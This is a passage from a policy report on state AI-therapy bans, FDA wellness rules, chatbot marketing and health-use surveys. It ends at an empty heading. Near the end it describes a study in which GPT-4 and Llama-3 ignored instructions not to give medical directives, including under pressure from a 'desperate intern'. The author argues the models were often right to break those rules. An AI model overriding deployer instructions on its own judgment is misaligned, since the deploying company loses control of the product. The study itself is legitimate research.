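Neither Illinois nor Nevada explains what counts as one violation. A popular app could owe millions of dollars if every user or conversation counted separately, but the fine would be a minor business expense if the whole product counted once. Illinois tells its regulator to consider the degree of harm.

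### Why published counts of bans differ

Counts of the states that ban AI therapy vary because some include states that have taken other action. An April 2026 map in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* marks five states with laws on therapy chatbots: Idaho, Illinois, Nevada, Tennessee and Utah. Utah is included even though it allows the chatbots. Lopopolo wrote in July about six states that had taken action, but only Illinois and Nevada had banned the practice. Texas and Pennsylvania had passed no new law and were using older ones against chatbot companies.

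The most common count of states that restrict or ban AI therapy chatbots is now seven. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) cites a report by the Transparency Coalition and adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont to Illinois and Nevada. In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed the same seven.

Five of the seven listed states restrict the service itself, according to the texts of their laws. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require a licensed or otherwise recognized professional, and Nevada bans systems specifically programmed to act as one. Tennessee restricts only claims. If that counts as a ban, Idaho and Nebraska belong on the list too, since they also forbid companies from presenting chatbots as professional care.

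Colorado is probably on the list because of the bill's history. An earlier summary from the Colorado General Assembly described a clause that would have barred anyone except regulated professionals from offering psychotherapy to the public. The enacted version does not contain that clause. The bill's sponsor, Representative Gretchen Rydin, still describes the law as prohibiting AI from independently providing therapy (Digital Health Insights, 2026). That description is accurate for a therapist who wants to hand clients over to a chatbot, but for a company with no therapists on staff, the act restricts what it can claim.

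### The chat assistant in Illinois, Nevada and Utah

The Illinois Act defines therapy to include anything that improves mental health. If the company sells the assistant as one that "helps you manage stress", it needs the Act's self-help exception, because the assistant's exercises and conversations plausibly "improve" someone's mental health. The company would have to persuade the state that a chatbot is a "material" or an "educational resource", words that fit a workbook better than a conversation. It would also have to show that it does not purport to offer therapy. If the Act's definition of therapy applies inside the exception, a claim to relieve stress is a claim to offer therapy, even though the advertisement doesn't use the word. The exception would then protect almost nothing, and would exclude even a book on how to be happier. The regulator will probably choose a looser reading,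 so the stress claim is likely to be safe, though the company can't be certain. Stephan of Earkick, which makes a mental health chatbot, called the law "very muddy" in a report that Newsday carried.

The claim "may help living well with anxiety" satisfies FDA's wording rule, but that gives it no special standing in Illinois, where naming a condition makes it riskier. The claim "treats anxiety disorder" clearly violates Illinois law, even for an FDA-authorized product, because the state has no exemption for authorized devices.

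Nevada would probably accept the stress advertisement, since stress is not a mental illness and the company has not implied that the assistant is a professional. The anxiety advertisement is harder to defend, because Nevada bans implied claims as well as explicit ones. But the company faces a greater risk from how it built the product. If it wrote instructions for the model to run a nightly session of cognitive behavioral therapy, the state could use them to argue that the assistant is specifically programmed to do a therapist's work, whatever the advertisement says. Advertising that the assistant "treats anxiety disorder" breaks the rules on both claims and programming.

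Utah law would allow all three versions. The assistant that treats anxiety disorder would have to identify itself as AI, label advertisements and protect users' data, because a reasonable user would think it offers therapy. The company would still need the FDA's permission to sell it. The stress version might be exempt from these duties, depending on how much its conversations resemble counseling. A company that is unsure could comply anyway and file a safety policy to qualify for the legal defense.

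### Assistants that never mention therapy

A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT can hold the same conversation as the stress app, but its developer may never have advertised it for mental health. Most of the therapy laws are unlikely to cover it.

Tennessee's law would apply only if the developer presented the assistant as a mental health professional. Vermont's law would also exclude most supportive conversations because it requires a final clinical decision. In Nevada, the developer can argue that it programmed the assistant for thousands of purposes and not specifically for therapy. That defense could weaken if the developer hired psychologists to train the model to respond better to people in distress. A careful developer could then have more legal exposure than a careless one, which Nevada's legislators presumably didn't intend.

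The law in Illinois is less certain. If a user describes a month of hopelessness and the assistant suggests coping strategies, the developer has arguably provided a service that improves mental health. The developer would answer that the assistant is a resource available to the public and does not purport to offer therapy. This reading seems likelier, and it makes an assistant that was not designed for mental health legally safer than one whose developer prepared it for such conversations. The statute has no obvious alternative reading, because enforcing its broad definition literally could make it illegal to offer the public any chatbot that responds kindly to sad people.

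Maine Representative Amy Kuhn's measure was meant to ensure that chatbots "such as ChatGPT" cannot replace live therapists, according to the Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*. The law Orrick describes forbids offering therapy services without a licensed professional, so it can't easily stop people from using a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT as a therapist if no company offers it as one.

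Idaho's law covers publicly available programs that mainly simulate human conversation and excludes those limited to narrow topics, so it is more likely to apply to a general-purpose assistant than to a specialized one. From July 2027, the developer of a covered assistant will need a protocol for responding to users who mention suicide, including reasonable efforts to refer them to crisis services. This duty does not depend on whether a conversation counts as therapy. If a start-up builds its own chatbot on someone else's foundation model, the start-up is responsible, not the model's developer.

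### Access to care

Supporters of the therapy laws argue that a license protects patients in ways that software doesn't, because licensed people have training and duties of confidentiality and can lose the right to practice. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois regulator, said that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals", according to OPEN MINDS's *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*. Beth Bixby, who runs Tides Family Services in Rhode Island, wrote that human clinicians are especially important for young people in the juvenile justice and child welfare systems, where trust and family involvement affect the outcome.

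Chatbots also have faults that a disclosure might not fix. Route Fifty's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* (2026) notes that they tend by design to be agreeable, which is dangerous for someone with suicidal thoughts. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who has studied AI in therapy, made a narrower objection, telling the Daily Herald that nobody should be able to find a "licensed" therapy bot in ChatGPT's store. A law like Tennessee's addresses this complaint without banning the service.

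Critics reply that many people can't get a human therapist. Pluribus News' *Can a chatbot be your therapist?* reports the argument that chatbots could fill gaps left by a shortage of providers. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* says that Nevada could prematurely deny its residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois enacts act prohibiting AI therapy* (2025) quotes Illinois's statement that its law would also protect the jobs of thousands of behavioral health providers, which gives critics another argument. Protecting jobs can lead to the same rule as protecting patients, but it doesn't help people who can't afford a therapist.

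FDA has not authorized any generative AI device for mental health, so companies still have to prove that these products are "safe and effective." The critics have a stronger argument about what happens if a company does prove it. Rhode Island would exempt an FDA-cleared product, and Vermont would allow a professional to prescribe it, but Illinois would keep banning it unless the legislature changed the law. The Illinois Act also has no exemption for research, unlike the laws in Rhode Island, Vermont and Maine. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add one for clinical research at academic medical centers, which would at least let hospitals test whether a therapy chatbot works.

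A ban on unlicensed therapy would not obviously have applied to the chatbots involved in the deaths that lawmakers cite. The Rhode Island legislature's announcement refers to parents who told Congress that their children had talked at length with AI companions before dying by suicide. Maldonado, who sponsored a Virginia bill modeled on the Illinois law, pointed to suicides by teenagers who had used chatbots that were not for therapy, according to the Ohio House page. New York's crisis referral rule addresses such products directly, although its value depends on how well a chatbot recognizes a crisis.

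The bans also affect access unevenly. A person in Illinois who can't find a therapist can still describe a panic attack to a general-purpose assistant, but the ban removes products whose makers call them therapy, including any they have tested on people with anxiety. Supporters could answer that people trust an app that calls itself a therapist more than a general assistant, so false confidence is a greater danger with the app. That is plausible for someone choosing an app for the first time, but less so for someone who already confides in an assistant every night. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Daily Herald that it remains to be seen how the Illinois ban will work in practice.

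### Whether federal law could displace these statutes

President Donald Trump has argued that state-by-state regulation of AI slows innovation, and he signed an executive order on AI in December 2025, according to the Missoula Current. In late September 2026, executives of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favors industry self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue states or attach conditions to some funding, but it can't repeal a state law. Congress could override these state laws by passing a federal law.

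Federal device law already overrides some state rules. Section 521 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a device that differ from FDA's or add to them. The Supreme Court has applied this clause according to how closely FDA reviewed the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it let patients pursue state-law claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) process. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked similar claims over a device with premarket approval.

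An FDA-cleared therapy chatbot would be closer to the device in *Lohr*, because FDA puts behavioral therapy software in class II. Its maker could argue that FDA's special requirements for this kind of software preempt a state ban. Illinois could reply that its Act governs who may practice therapy and sets no standard for devices. States have long licensed health professionals, and courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to take over such a traditional state power unless it clearly said so.

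A company can't use section 521 against a state law if its wellness chatbot is not a device. If the chatbot is a device but FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules, the company's argument is weak because FDA has imposed few requirements that a state law could conflict with. The stress app therefore avoids federal review but has no federal protection from a state ban.

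## How companies keep AI products on the wellness side

A company that sells a chat assistant for stress avoids FDA review only while the assistant looks like a wellness product. Customers can ask it about any problem, and FDA can consider more than the advertisement. Companies therefore rely on wellness positioning, which means choosing wording, design and terms of service that keep a product outside medical regulation. The maker of an honest stress app would make many of the same choices, so they don't prove that a company is hiding a medical product.

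### Support, coach, companion

Most companies that sell mental health chatbots avoid saying that they provide therapy. ClearHealthCosts (2026), a health care news site, collected slogans from about ten of them. Headspace calls its chatbot Ebb an "empathetic AI companion", Cass offers "personalized behavioral health coaching" and Tess offers "on-demand emotional support". Frederic Reamer, a professor emeritus of social work who has written a book on AI in the behavioral health professions, guesses that lawyers are helping the companies "walk that fine line".

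Calling an app a "friend" or "coach" helps keep it on the wellness side because friends and coaches can offer support without a license. Verbs matter too. Youper's maker says the app helps people track their mood, reflect on their wellbeing and organize their thoughts in a journal. These verbs describe what the user does, whereas "treat" and "diagnose" describe what a professional does to a patient.

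Naming a condition is riskier than describing feelings. Elomia's maker offers help with "anxious feelings, low mood, stress", which could describe a bad week or a psychiatric disorder. AIME's maker mentions "overcoming anxiety and depression". FDA's wellness policy allows only two set phrases in claims that name a disease, and neither includes "overcoming". The company may not have checked the slogan against the policy, or it may think FDA is unlikely to object.

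Customers can push a company toward medical wording. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reports that Earkick at first avoided calling its panda chatbot a therapist. After users called it one in their reviews, the company adopted the word so that the app would show up in searches. In September 2025, Earkick changed "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care" on its website.

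Other companies still use the word "therapy". KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* identified some 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026. Developers often used "therapy" as a marketing term while noting in small print that the apps could not diagnose or treat disease. One app promised "immediate help during panic attacks", and another offered relief from anxiety and stress 2.3 times faster, without giving a comparison. This was a journalists' count, not a formal study, and it doesn't give the number of apps that made each kind of claim. Because the reporters were looking for therapy apps, the count can't show how common the word is among mental health apps in general.

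The same review casts some doubt on Reamer's description of careful lawyers. Several apps' App Store pages said they did not track users or share their data with advertisers, but their makers' privacy policies described both practices. Two makers told the reporters that they had put the policies together in error, so at least some small developers evidently don't read their own policies closely.

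In *FDA's 2026 General Wellness Policy and What It Means for Manufacturers* (National Law Review, 2026), the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson advises makers of wearables to document a wellness purpose and then review advertisements, screens, notifications and support content together. It recommends removing references to diseases, anything that sounds diagnostic and the phrase "medical grade", which FDA had cited against WHOOP, and repeating the review before every update. This is practical for a fitness band, whose makers write every screen in advance, but a language model writes new text for each user, so the company can only check samples.

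Reamer, who has served as an expert witness in malpractice and licensing cases, doubts that wording protects companies in Illinois or Nevada. He expects those states to ask whether a product meets their definition of therapy "regardless of what they call it". Wording probably matters slightly more than he suggests, because the Illinois exception for self-help material depends partly on whether a company purports to offer therapy.

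How a company describes its product matters more under federal law. In an Institute of Government and Public Affairs Q&A, law professor Sara Gerke said that FDA does not regulate health chatbots presented as "wellness" tools. That fairly describes how FDA has treated chatbots so far, but FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter about its blood pressure feature even though the company presented it as a wellness tool.

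### Disclaimers and terms of service

Companies make their clearest denials of providing medical care in the small print. OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat had a six-figure number of downloads by December 2025, and its founder, Anton Ilin, told KFF Health News that "people are looking for therapy". But according to its privacy policy, the app "does not provide medical advice, diagnosis, treatment, or crisis intervention".

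Some terms of service also describe the product in wellness language. The New York company Slingshot AI makes a chatbot called Ash, and its license terms defined Ash's services as guiding people through "self-help methods" toward goals such as relaxation, self-esteem and emotional balance (Slingshot AI, 2024). Relaxation and self-esteem are on FDA's list of general wellness subjects. Slingshot wrote these terms more than a year before Illinois exempted self-help materials from its therapy ban, so it was not copying that exemption.

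OpenAI instead restricts what customers may do. Its *Usage policies* of October 2025 barred anyone from using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without suitable involvement by a licensed professional. ChatGPT could still answer medical and legal questions, although some people thought OpenAI had banned it from doing so. The rule was not new, as PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* cites archived screenshots showing the same language in March 2025.

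Lawyers and reporters mostly read the clause as protection for OpenAI. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note from the law firm Baker Donelson, points out that people could still ask for medical advice and describes the changes as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) takes a similar view and says that Google and Anthropic, which make Gemini and Claude, also use such disclaimers.

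The clause makes most sense for businesses. A start-up that used OpenAI's model to sell personal medical advice would clearly have needed a clinician. Executives told KFF Health News that smaller apps do run on OpenAI's models. The clause makes less sense for someone who asks ChatGPT about her own prescriptions, because ChatGPT itself provides the advice. OpenAI revised the policies again on November 20, 2026, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer requirements for "high-stakes uses" among the changes.

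### Limits on what the chatbot answers

A company can also have its chatbot tell users the product's limits. In slides that FDA has published, Slingshot compared Ash's replies with those of an unnamed AI "not designed for wellbeing". When a user asks whether it can act like a therapist, the other AI answers yes, lists techniques it can teach, and adds that it has no license. Ash replies that it is "not a therapist!" and can help with "non-clinical challenges".

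In another example, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder worries about being able to wash their hands on a trip. The other AI recommends packing sanitizer and mapping out places to stop, while Ash asks about the trip and how the user has handled travel before. Slingshot presents Ash's reply as caution about clinical concerns, and Ash does avoid giving advice that could feed a compulsion. But it doesn't decline the subject or send the user to a professional. A good therapist might have asked the same question, so the reply is weak evidence that Ash stays out of therapy.

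Slingshot picked these examples, and each shows a single reply. The company also lists broader design rules, such as not supporting endless conversations, encouraging time with other people and directing users in danger to crisis services run by humans.

Earkick also limits its app's role. Shastri reports that the app's panda urges users to find a therapist if their mental health worsens, and that a "panic button" calls someone they trust. Earkick does not call the police if a user mentions self-harm. Chief executive Karin Andrea Stephan says the company never designed the app for suicide prevention.

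Referring users to professionals carries a small legal risk, because a company that tells a user what is wrong is close to diagnosing. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a law firm bulletin, explains that under FDA's 2026 wellness guidance, a wearable may suggest seeing a professional when a reading is out of range. The notification should not name a disease, include a clinical threshold or call the reading diagnostic. If a company applied the same advice to a chatbot, "You might want to talk to someone about this" would be safer than "You may have depression", although the second message might do more to get someone to a doctor.

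Limits of this kind depend on the software recognizing when a user has moved from ordinary stress to something worse. Yara AI, which offered a chatbot trained with mental health experts, had to decide what it would count as mental health support and what as health care. It found that language models struggled to track changes over time, so the chatbot had trouble judging whether it was still suitable for a given user. Co-founder Joe Braidwood closed Yara in November 2025 and wrote that AI becomes dangerous, not just inadequate, for someone truly vulnerable.

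*The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) presents the closure as a decision about safety, but there was also a commercial reason. Braidwood said the Illinois law had made it harder to raise money (*AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*, Behavioral Health Business, 2025).

Talkspace, an online therapy company, has more options because it employs clinicians. According to ClearHealthCosts, the company said its chatbot Tee has "algorithmic blockades" so that a clinician can step in if a conversation becomes too negative. Its chief executive told investors that he eventually wants insurers to pay for the company's automated tool. Insurers usually pay for treatment, so that plan could be hard to combine with a wellness label.

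### Separate versions for separate rules

Woebot Health worked on wellness and medical products at the same time. Its chatbot, launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, used techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy to guide people through conversations about anxiety and other problems. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* notes that FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved Woebot for Adults, Woebot for Adolescents or Woebot for Maternal Health. The company was also developing a second product for new mothers, WB001, a treatment for postpartum depression that it was taking through FDA. FDA gave WB001 breakthrough designation in 2021, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

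The company retired its nonprescription app on June 30, 2025. Founder Alison Darcy told Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, that it did so because of the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements for authorization. Those requirements were already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI, and FDA had issued no guidance on how to test products built on language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new that would avoid FDA.

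Her account explains the trouble with WB001 better than it explains why the nonprescription app closed, since Woebot had been offering that app without authorization. The app may have closed because the company's finances depended on eventually selling an authorized treatment, but Aguilar's newsletter doesn't confirm or rule this out. Either way, the company had tried to work with FDA and then chose to keep its next product away from the agency.

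Wysa, another mental health chatbot, also has separate versions, which differ in who obtains them. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, the consumer app has more than 6 million users in 105 countries and accepts people from age 13. Schools and health boards, largely in the United Kingdom, provide a different version for children and young people. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, limited its findings to the consumer app, so parents can't assume they apply to the other version.

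OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to health care organizations. Its terms, as summarized in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, bar customers from using it to analyze medical images, heart tracings, genomic sequences or the results of diagnostic tests on samples. Customers must also check its output independently before making clinical decisions. These terms closely match the conditions for the decision support exclusion in US device law. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* adds that the service is not a substitute for licensed professionals and that the company is not liable for any diagnosis or treatment a patient receives.

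That exclusion doesn't cover products for patients, so the consumer product needs a different justification. OpenAI released it in January 2026 as ChatGPT Health and describes it as a product for "health and wellness".

### Therapists that users create

Some companies host a "therapist" without designing one. On Character.AI, people chat with characters that other users can create, including athletes, celebrities, study buddies and therapists, according to KFF Health News. The company can say that it provides a tool for fiction and that a user supplied the word "therapist". Pennsylvania sought to hold the company responsible anyway when it sued in 2026, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had unlawfully presented itself as a licensed medical professional.

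OpenAI lets users build and publish customized versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. OpenAI's *Service terms* require the builder to ensure that everything published about a GPT is "complete, accurate, and not misleading". OpenAI may remove any GPT at any time without notice. Someone who publishes a "licensed therapist" GPT breaks the terms, but OpenAI's model still generates its replies.

A company that has never noticed the therapist characters on its platform has a good defense under both FDA's intent test and Nevada's ban on claims that a provider knowingly causes its system to make. That defense weakens once the company knows about the characters and recommends them to users.

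### Leaving a state or country

After Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, Slingshot stopped letting people in the state create profiles on Ash. A message in the app said the state was "currently figuring out how to set policies around services like Ash", according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). The governor had already signed the law. In another message, quoted by Shastri, the company asked users to email their legislators and complained that Illinois had banned apps like Ash while leaving other chatbots "free to cause harm".

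Earkick stayed in Illinois under the same law. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) advised AI platforms that work with the state's therapy industry to "closely scrutinize their operations", which leaves each company to decide whether to stay. Slingshot had more reason to leave because, only weeks before the ban, it had advertised Ash as an AI designed for therapy.

In January 2026, Slingshot also told users in the United Kingdom that Ash would no longer be available, citing concerns about breaking regulations. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?*, wrote that British rules leave "little wiggle room" for products that claim to be wellness tools. That overstates the rules, which leave an app for ordinary stress outside device law. Ash was a harder case because of what Slingshot had said about therapy, and the company may have decided that leaving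 was easier than arguing about it.

OpenAI opened early access to ChatGPT Health only to users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The company confirmed that it would need to work through extra compliance measures in the UK and EU before launching there, according to Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*. A company confident that its product is only for wellness would normally have less to work through, although privacy law may account for some of the delay.

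### Ash and ChatGPT Health side by side

The information about Ash in the table below comes from Slingshot AI's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025), the company's current App Store listing and the website answers reproduced in the slides for FDA. The information about ChatGPT Health comes from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) and the fine print quoted in Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a 'Dedicated Space' for Medical Questions*.

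| | Ash | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | "The first AI designed for therapy" at launch; "mental health and emotional support" in the App Store | A dedicated space for "health and wellness" that helps people feel informed and prepared |
| Terms and disclaimers | Not for treating, tracking or diagnosing disorders; not for use in a crisis | Not for diagnosing or treating any health condition; supports clinicians' care without replacing it |
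| Visible features | Conversation by voice or text, weekly insights, a personal program, a Health Score | Links to medical records and Apple Health, explanations of lab results, meal ideas for people taking GLP-1 drugs |
| Where they agree | Help with stress, relationships and personal goals | Preparing for appointments, suggesting workouts, comparing insurance |
| Where they conflict | Therapy language at launch; "therapeutic style" in the App Store | Interpreting one person's medical data |

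Slingshot's launch announcement conflicts most clearly with the company's disclaimers. In it, Slingshot said Ash had learned from data on dozens of therapeutic approaches and would take users on a "therapeutic journey". The company also quoted an adviser, Thomas Insel, the former head of the National Institute of Mental Health, as saying the intervention could deliver "high-quality, evidence-based therapy". In the same announcement, Slingshot's head of clinical research said the company was not trying to replicate traditional therapy.

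The App Store listing is more careful but not entirely consistent. Slingshot promises "professional guidance" and the "precise modalities and therapeutic style" that each person needs, then says that Ash does not provide medical advice. The Health Score, which users fill in each week, would conflict with the statement that Ash doesn't track disorders if it measured depression, for example, but not if it measured how rested someone feels. The app is listed under "Health & Fitness", which fits the wellness label.

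Slingshot can also choose which results to publicize. Aguilar (2025) reported in November that the company was claiming improvements in depression and anxiety symptoms from a 300-person trial. ClearHealthCosts notes that the trial had no control group, so the improvements could have had other causes. In its slides for FDA, Slingshot cited a ten-week study with New York University, apparently the same one, but reported only the results on loneliness, outings and relationships. The App Store listing also mentions progress toward goals and new relationships. Because loneliness is not a disease, these results support a wellness claim rather than the medical claim that the depression results would support.

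OpenAI's wording for ChatGPT Health is consistent, but it is in tension with the product's features. The company suggests asking "How's my cholesterol trending?" and says it evaluates the underlying model against "clinical standards", using assessments that physicians helped write. Explaining a blood test in plain language is not necessarily diagnosis, and patients can find similar explanations in books. But Numan plans a similar feature for its wellness coach, and delegates at the British regulator's workshop thought the feature would bring the coach close to the boundary. The GLP-1 meal ideas also resemble the delegates' example of lifestyle advice for patients on obesity medication.

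Giving health its own space also makes it harder to argue that the product is general-purpose. When users start a health conversation in ordinary ChatGPT, OpenAI suggests they move to the dedicated space, which has stronger privacy protections. This probably benefits users, but it means the company has built and advertised a product specifically for health.

### The companies' defense

Companies can point out that the exemption is lawful and that FDA publishes the phrases they may use. On this view, a company that checks its wording against the guidance is following the rules. In its slides for FDA, Slingshot asked the agency to keep applying the wellness guidance, arguing that the benefits of access outweigh a "residual, low risk". It cited FDA's digital health policy during the COVID-19 pandemic as proof that relaxed enforcement can encourage innovation while protecting health. That policy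 dates from before companies sold chatbots like Ash, so it provides little evidence about their risks.

The companies also argue that review is slow, expensive and badly suited to models that keep changing. Woebot's experience and research on these products support this. Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University, who specializes in trial design for digital health, told KFF Health News that FDA gives "no rigorous advice" on testing standards. A spokesperson for FDA's parent department replied that companies must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before selling AI-based products that fall under the agency's rules. The spokesperson didn't really address how companies should show this, which was Blease's concern.

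Therabot shows how careful testing can delay a product's release. Researchers at Dartmouth College built the generative chatbot to treat people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders and tested it in a randomized trial, with a human monitoring every interaction. After eight weeks, users had meaningfully lower symptoms than people who did not use it. The team published the results in March 2025, but Shastri reported that the app was still in testing that fall and not widely available, while people could already download Ash almost anywhere in the country. Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab leads the research, wants the field to be more cautious but objects that Illinois offers developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective.

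This is a good argument for a faster review process but a weaker defense of therapy language on unreviewed products. A company that can't yet prove its chatbot treats anxiety can stop suggesting that it does, as Earkick did when it went back to the term "self care".

The companies' last argument is that disclaimers tell users what they are getting. OhSofia!'s executives don't think their product's name is confusing, because the app contains disclaimers. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told KFF Health News that many of the apps "overrepresent themselves" and that people who wrongly believe they have had treatment may delay getting real care. Torous has the better argument about OhSofia!, since everyone who downloads the app sees the word "therapy" and few people read privacy policies. Slingshot has a stronger case for Ash, which tells users it isn't a therapist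 if they ask, though those who don't ask would still need to read the small print.

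## What users do with these products, and how the products respond

OpenAI tells users in the fine print that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosing or treating any condition, and companies that sell chatbots for emotional support usually give similar warnings. Many people still use chatbots to diagnose themselves. Researchers testing the products have also received answers that go well beyond general wellness advice.

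### How many people ask chatbots about their health

A quarter of American adults use AI chatbots to figure out what is causing their symptoms, and 22% use them for information about treatments, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). In the survey of 3,488 adults, conducted in late June 2026, 51% said they used chatbots, so about half of chatbot users ask about symptoms.

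The health policy research organization KFF (2026) found that 16% of adults had used AI for mental health information in the past year, compared with 29% for physical health. The pollster, SSRS, interviewed a national sample of 1,343 adults online or by telephone in February and March (*KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, 2026). According to KFF figures cited in the hospital association HAP's *Chatbots and Health Advice*, 28% of people under 30 had used AI for mental health information, compared with 8% of people over 50.

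Other surveys produced different totals, partly because the pollsters asked different questions. In a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, a quarter had used AI for physical or mental health information, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). The best evidence of growth comes from KFF, which has asked about monthly use more than once. It found that 17% of adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month in 2024. The figure had reached 29% by 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* (2026).

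Speed is the most common reason people give for using AI for health information, but cost also matters, and some people use a chatbot in place of a doctor. In KFF's 2026 poll, 19% of people who used AI for health information said being unable to afford a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same about not having a regular one. Gallup found that more than half used AI before or after seeing a doctor, while 14% of recent users said they could not pay for a visit.

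Nearly all the people in Pew's survey who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, but people often can't tell whether such information is correct. In an earlier Pew survey, covered by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated chatbots as extremely or very accurate.

These figures show that the wellness label poorly describes how people use general-purpose assistants. They provide little evidence about apps such as Ash or Earkick, because the pollsters asked about chatbots in general. They also have limited legal weight, because a company's knowledge of such use doesn't automatically make its product a device. Still, a large developer can no longer plausibly claim not to know that people use its assistant for diagnosis.

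### Disappearing disclaimers

Companies often say that disclaimers tell users what they are getting. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often AI models' answers to medical questions include one. The researchers collected 500 questions of the kind people type into search engines, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. They asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek each question three times.

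GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model included, gave a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. It did so in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about medication safety. The 2025 models gave a disclaimer in 0.97% of answers. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, never gave one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in about 2% of answers.

The researchers counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer was no substitute for professional advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count. Many answers without a disclaimer may have advised the person to see a doctor, which is arguably more useful than a reminder that the writer is a machine. The researchers also used the models through programming interfaces, so they did not see any notices that a company's app displays around the conversation.

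They ran a similar test with medical images and reported that the share of responses with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 average is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. The text results are safer to rely on, although the newest models in the study date from early 2025 and current ones may behave differently.

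Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, but they did not test whether disclaimers change what people do. The usage figures suggest that disclaimers don't stop people from asking. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* also notes that the public increasingly uses general-purpose models for health decisions despite the companies' warnings. Disclaimers might still make people more likely to check an answer. To find out, researchers would have to show disclaimers to a random subset of users and compare how often the two groups checked answers.

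The decline in disclaimers matters legally in Colorado, whose exemption for wellness tools requires one. A company that builds such a tool on a recent model would be wise to put the disclaimer in the app itself, because the model probably won't generate it.

### Telling a model to stay out of device territory

Some companies rely on instructions to keep a chatbot within a wellness or non-device role. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether this works for the decision support exemption, using 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office without FDA authorization, and that it could support a professional's judgment but not replace or direct it. They also specifically told it not to give a diagnosis or treatment directive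 in an emergency.

The researchers then asked each model about preventive care and about an emergency, such as cardiac arrest, stroke or opioid overdose, in each of five medical specialties. They repeated each scenario five times. Both models' final answers about preventive care stayed within the rules. Llama-3 sometimes began to give device-like advice, then replaced it with an apology, which suggests that a separate filter removed the advice.

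In emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama-3 did so 52% of the time. Adding 48 examples from FDA guidance did not improve the overall rates. The researchers also tried a message from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do, but a plain request was usually enough to get device-like advice.

The models were often right to break their instructions, because a model that followed them perfectly would have withheld good advice as well as bad. If someone has overdosed on opioids, for example, a good answer tells the people nearby to call emergency services and give naloxone, which reverses the overdose. The researchers rated all the suggestions as clinically appropriate. That seems generous, since Llama-3 suggested aspirin for a stroke, and aspirin can be dangerous if the stroke involves bleeding.

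In this study, a prompt alone did not reliably keep those two models in a legal category. This result doesn't show that GPT-4 was a medical device, because OpenAI did not sell it as one and the researchers assigned it the role. In an earlier version of the study, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) wrote that decision support for patients is a device whatever its content. That is true of products intended for that use, but it doesn't address whether a general-purpose assistant has a medical purpose.

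The researchers did not test stronger controls, such as extra training or a second model that checks each answer. The FDA has since relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation, so reviewers might now score some of the replies differently.

### ChatGPT Health's triage advice

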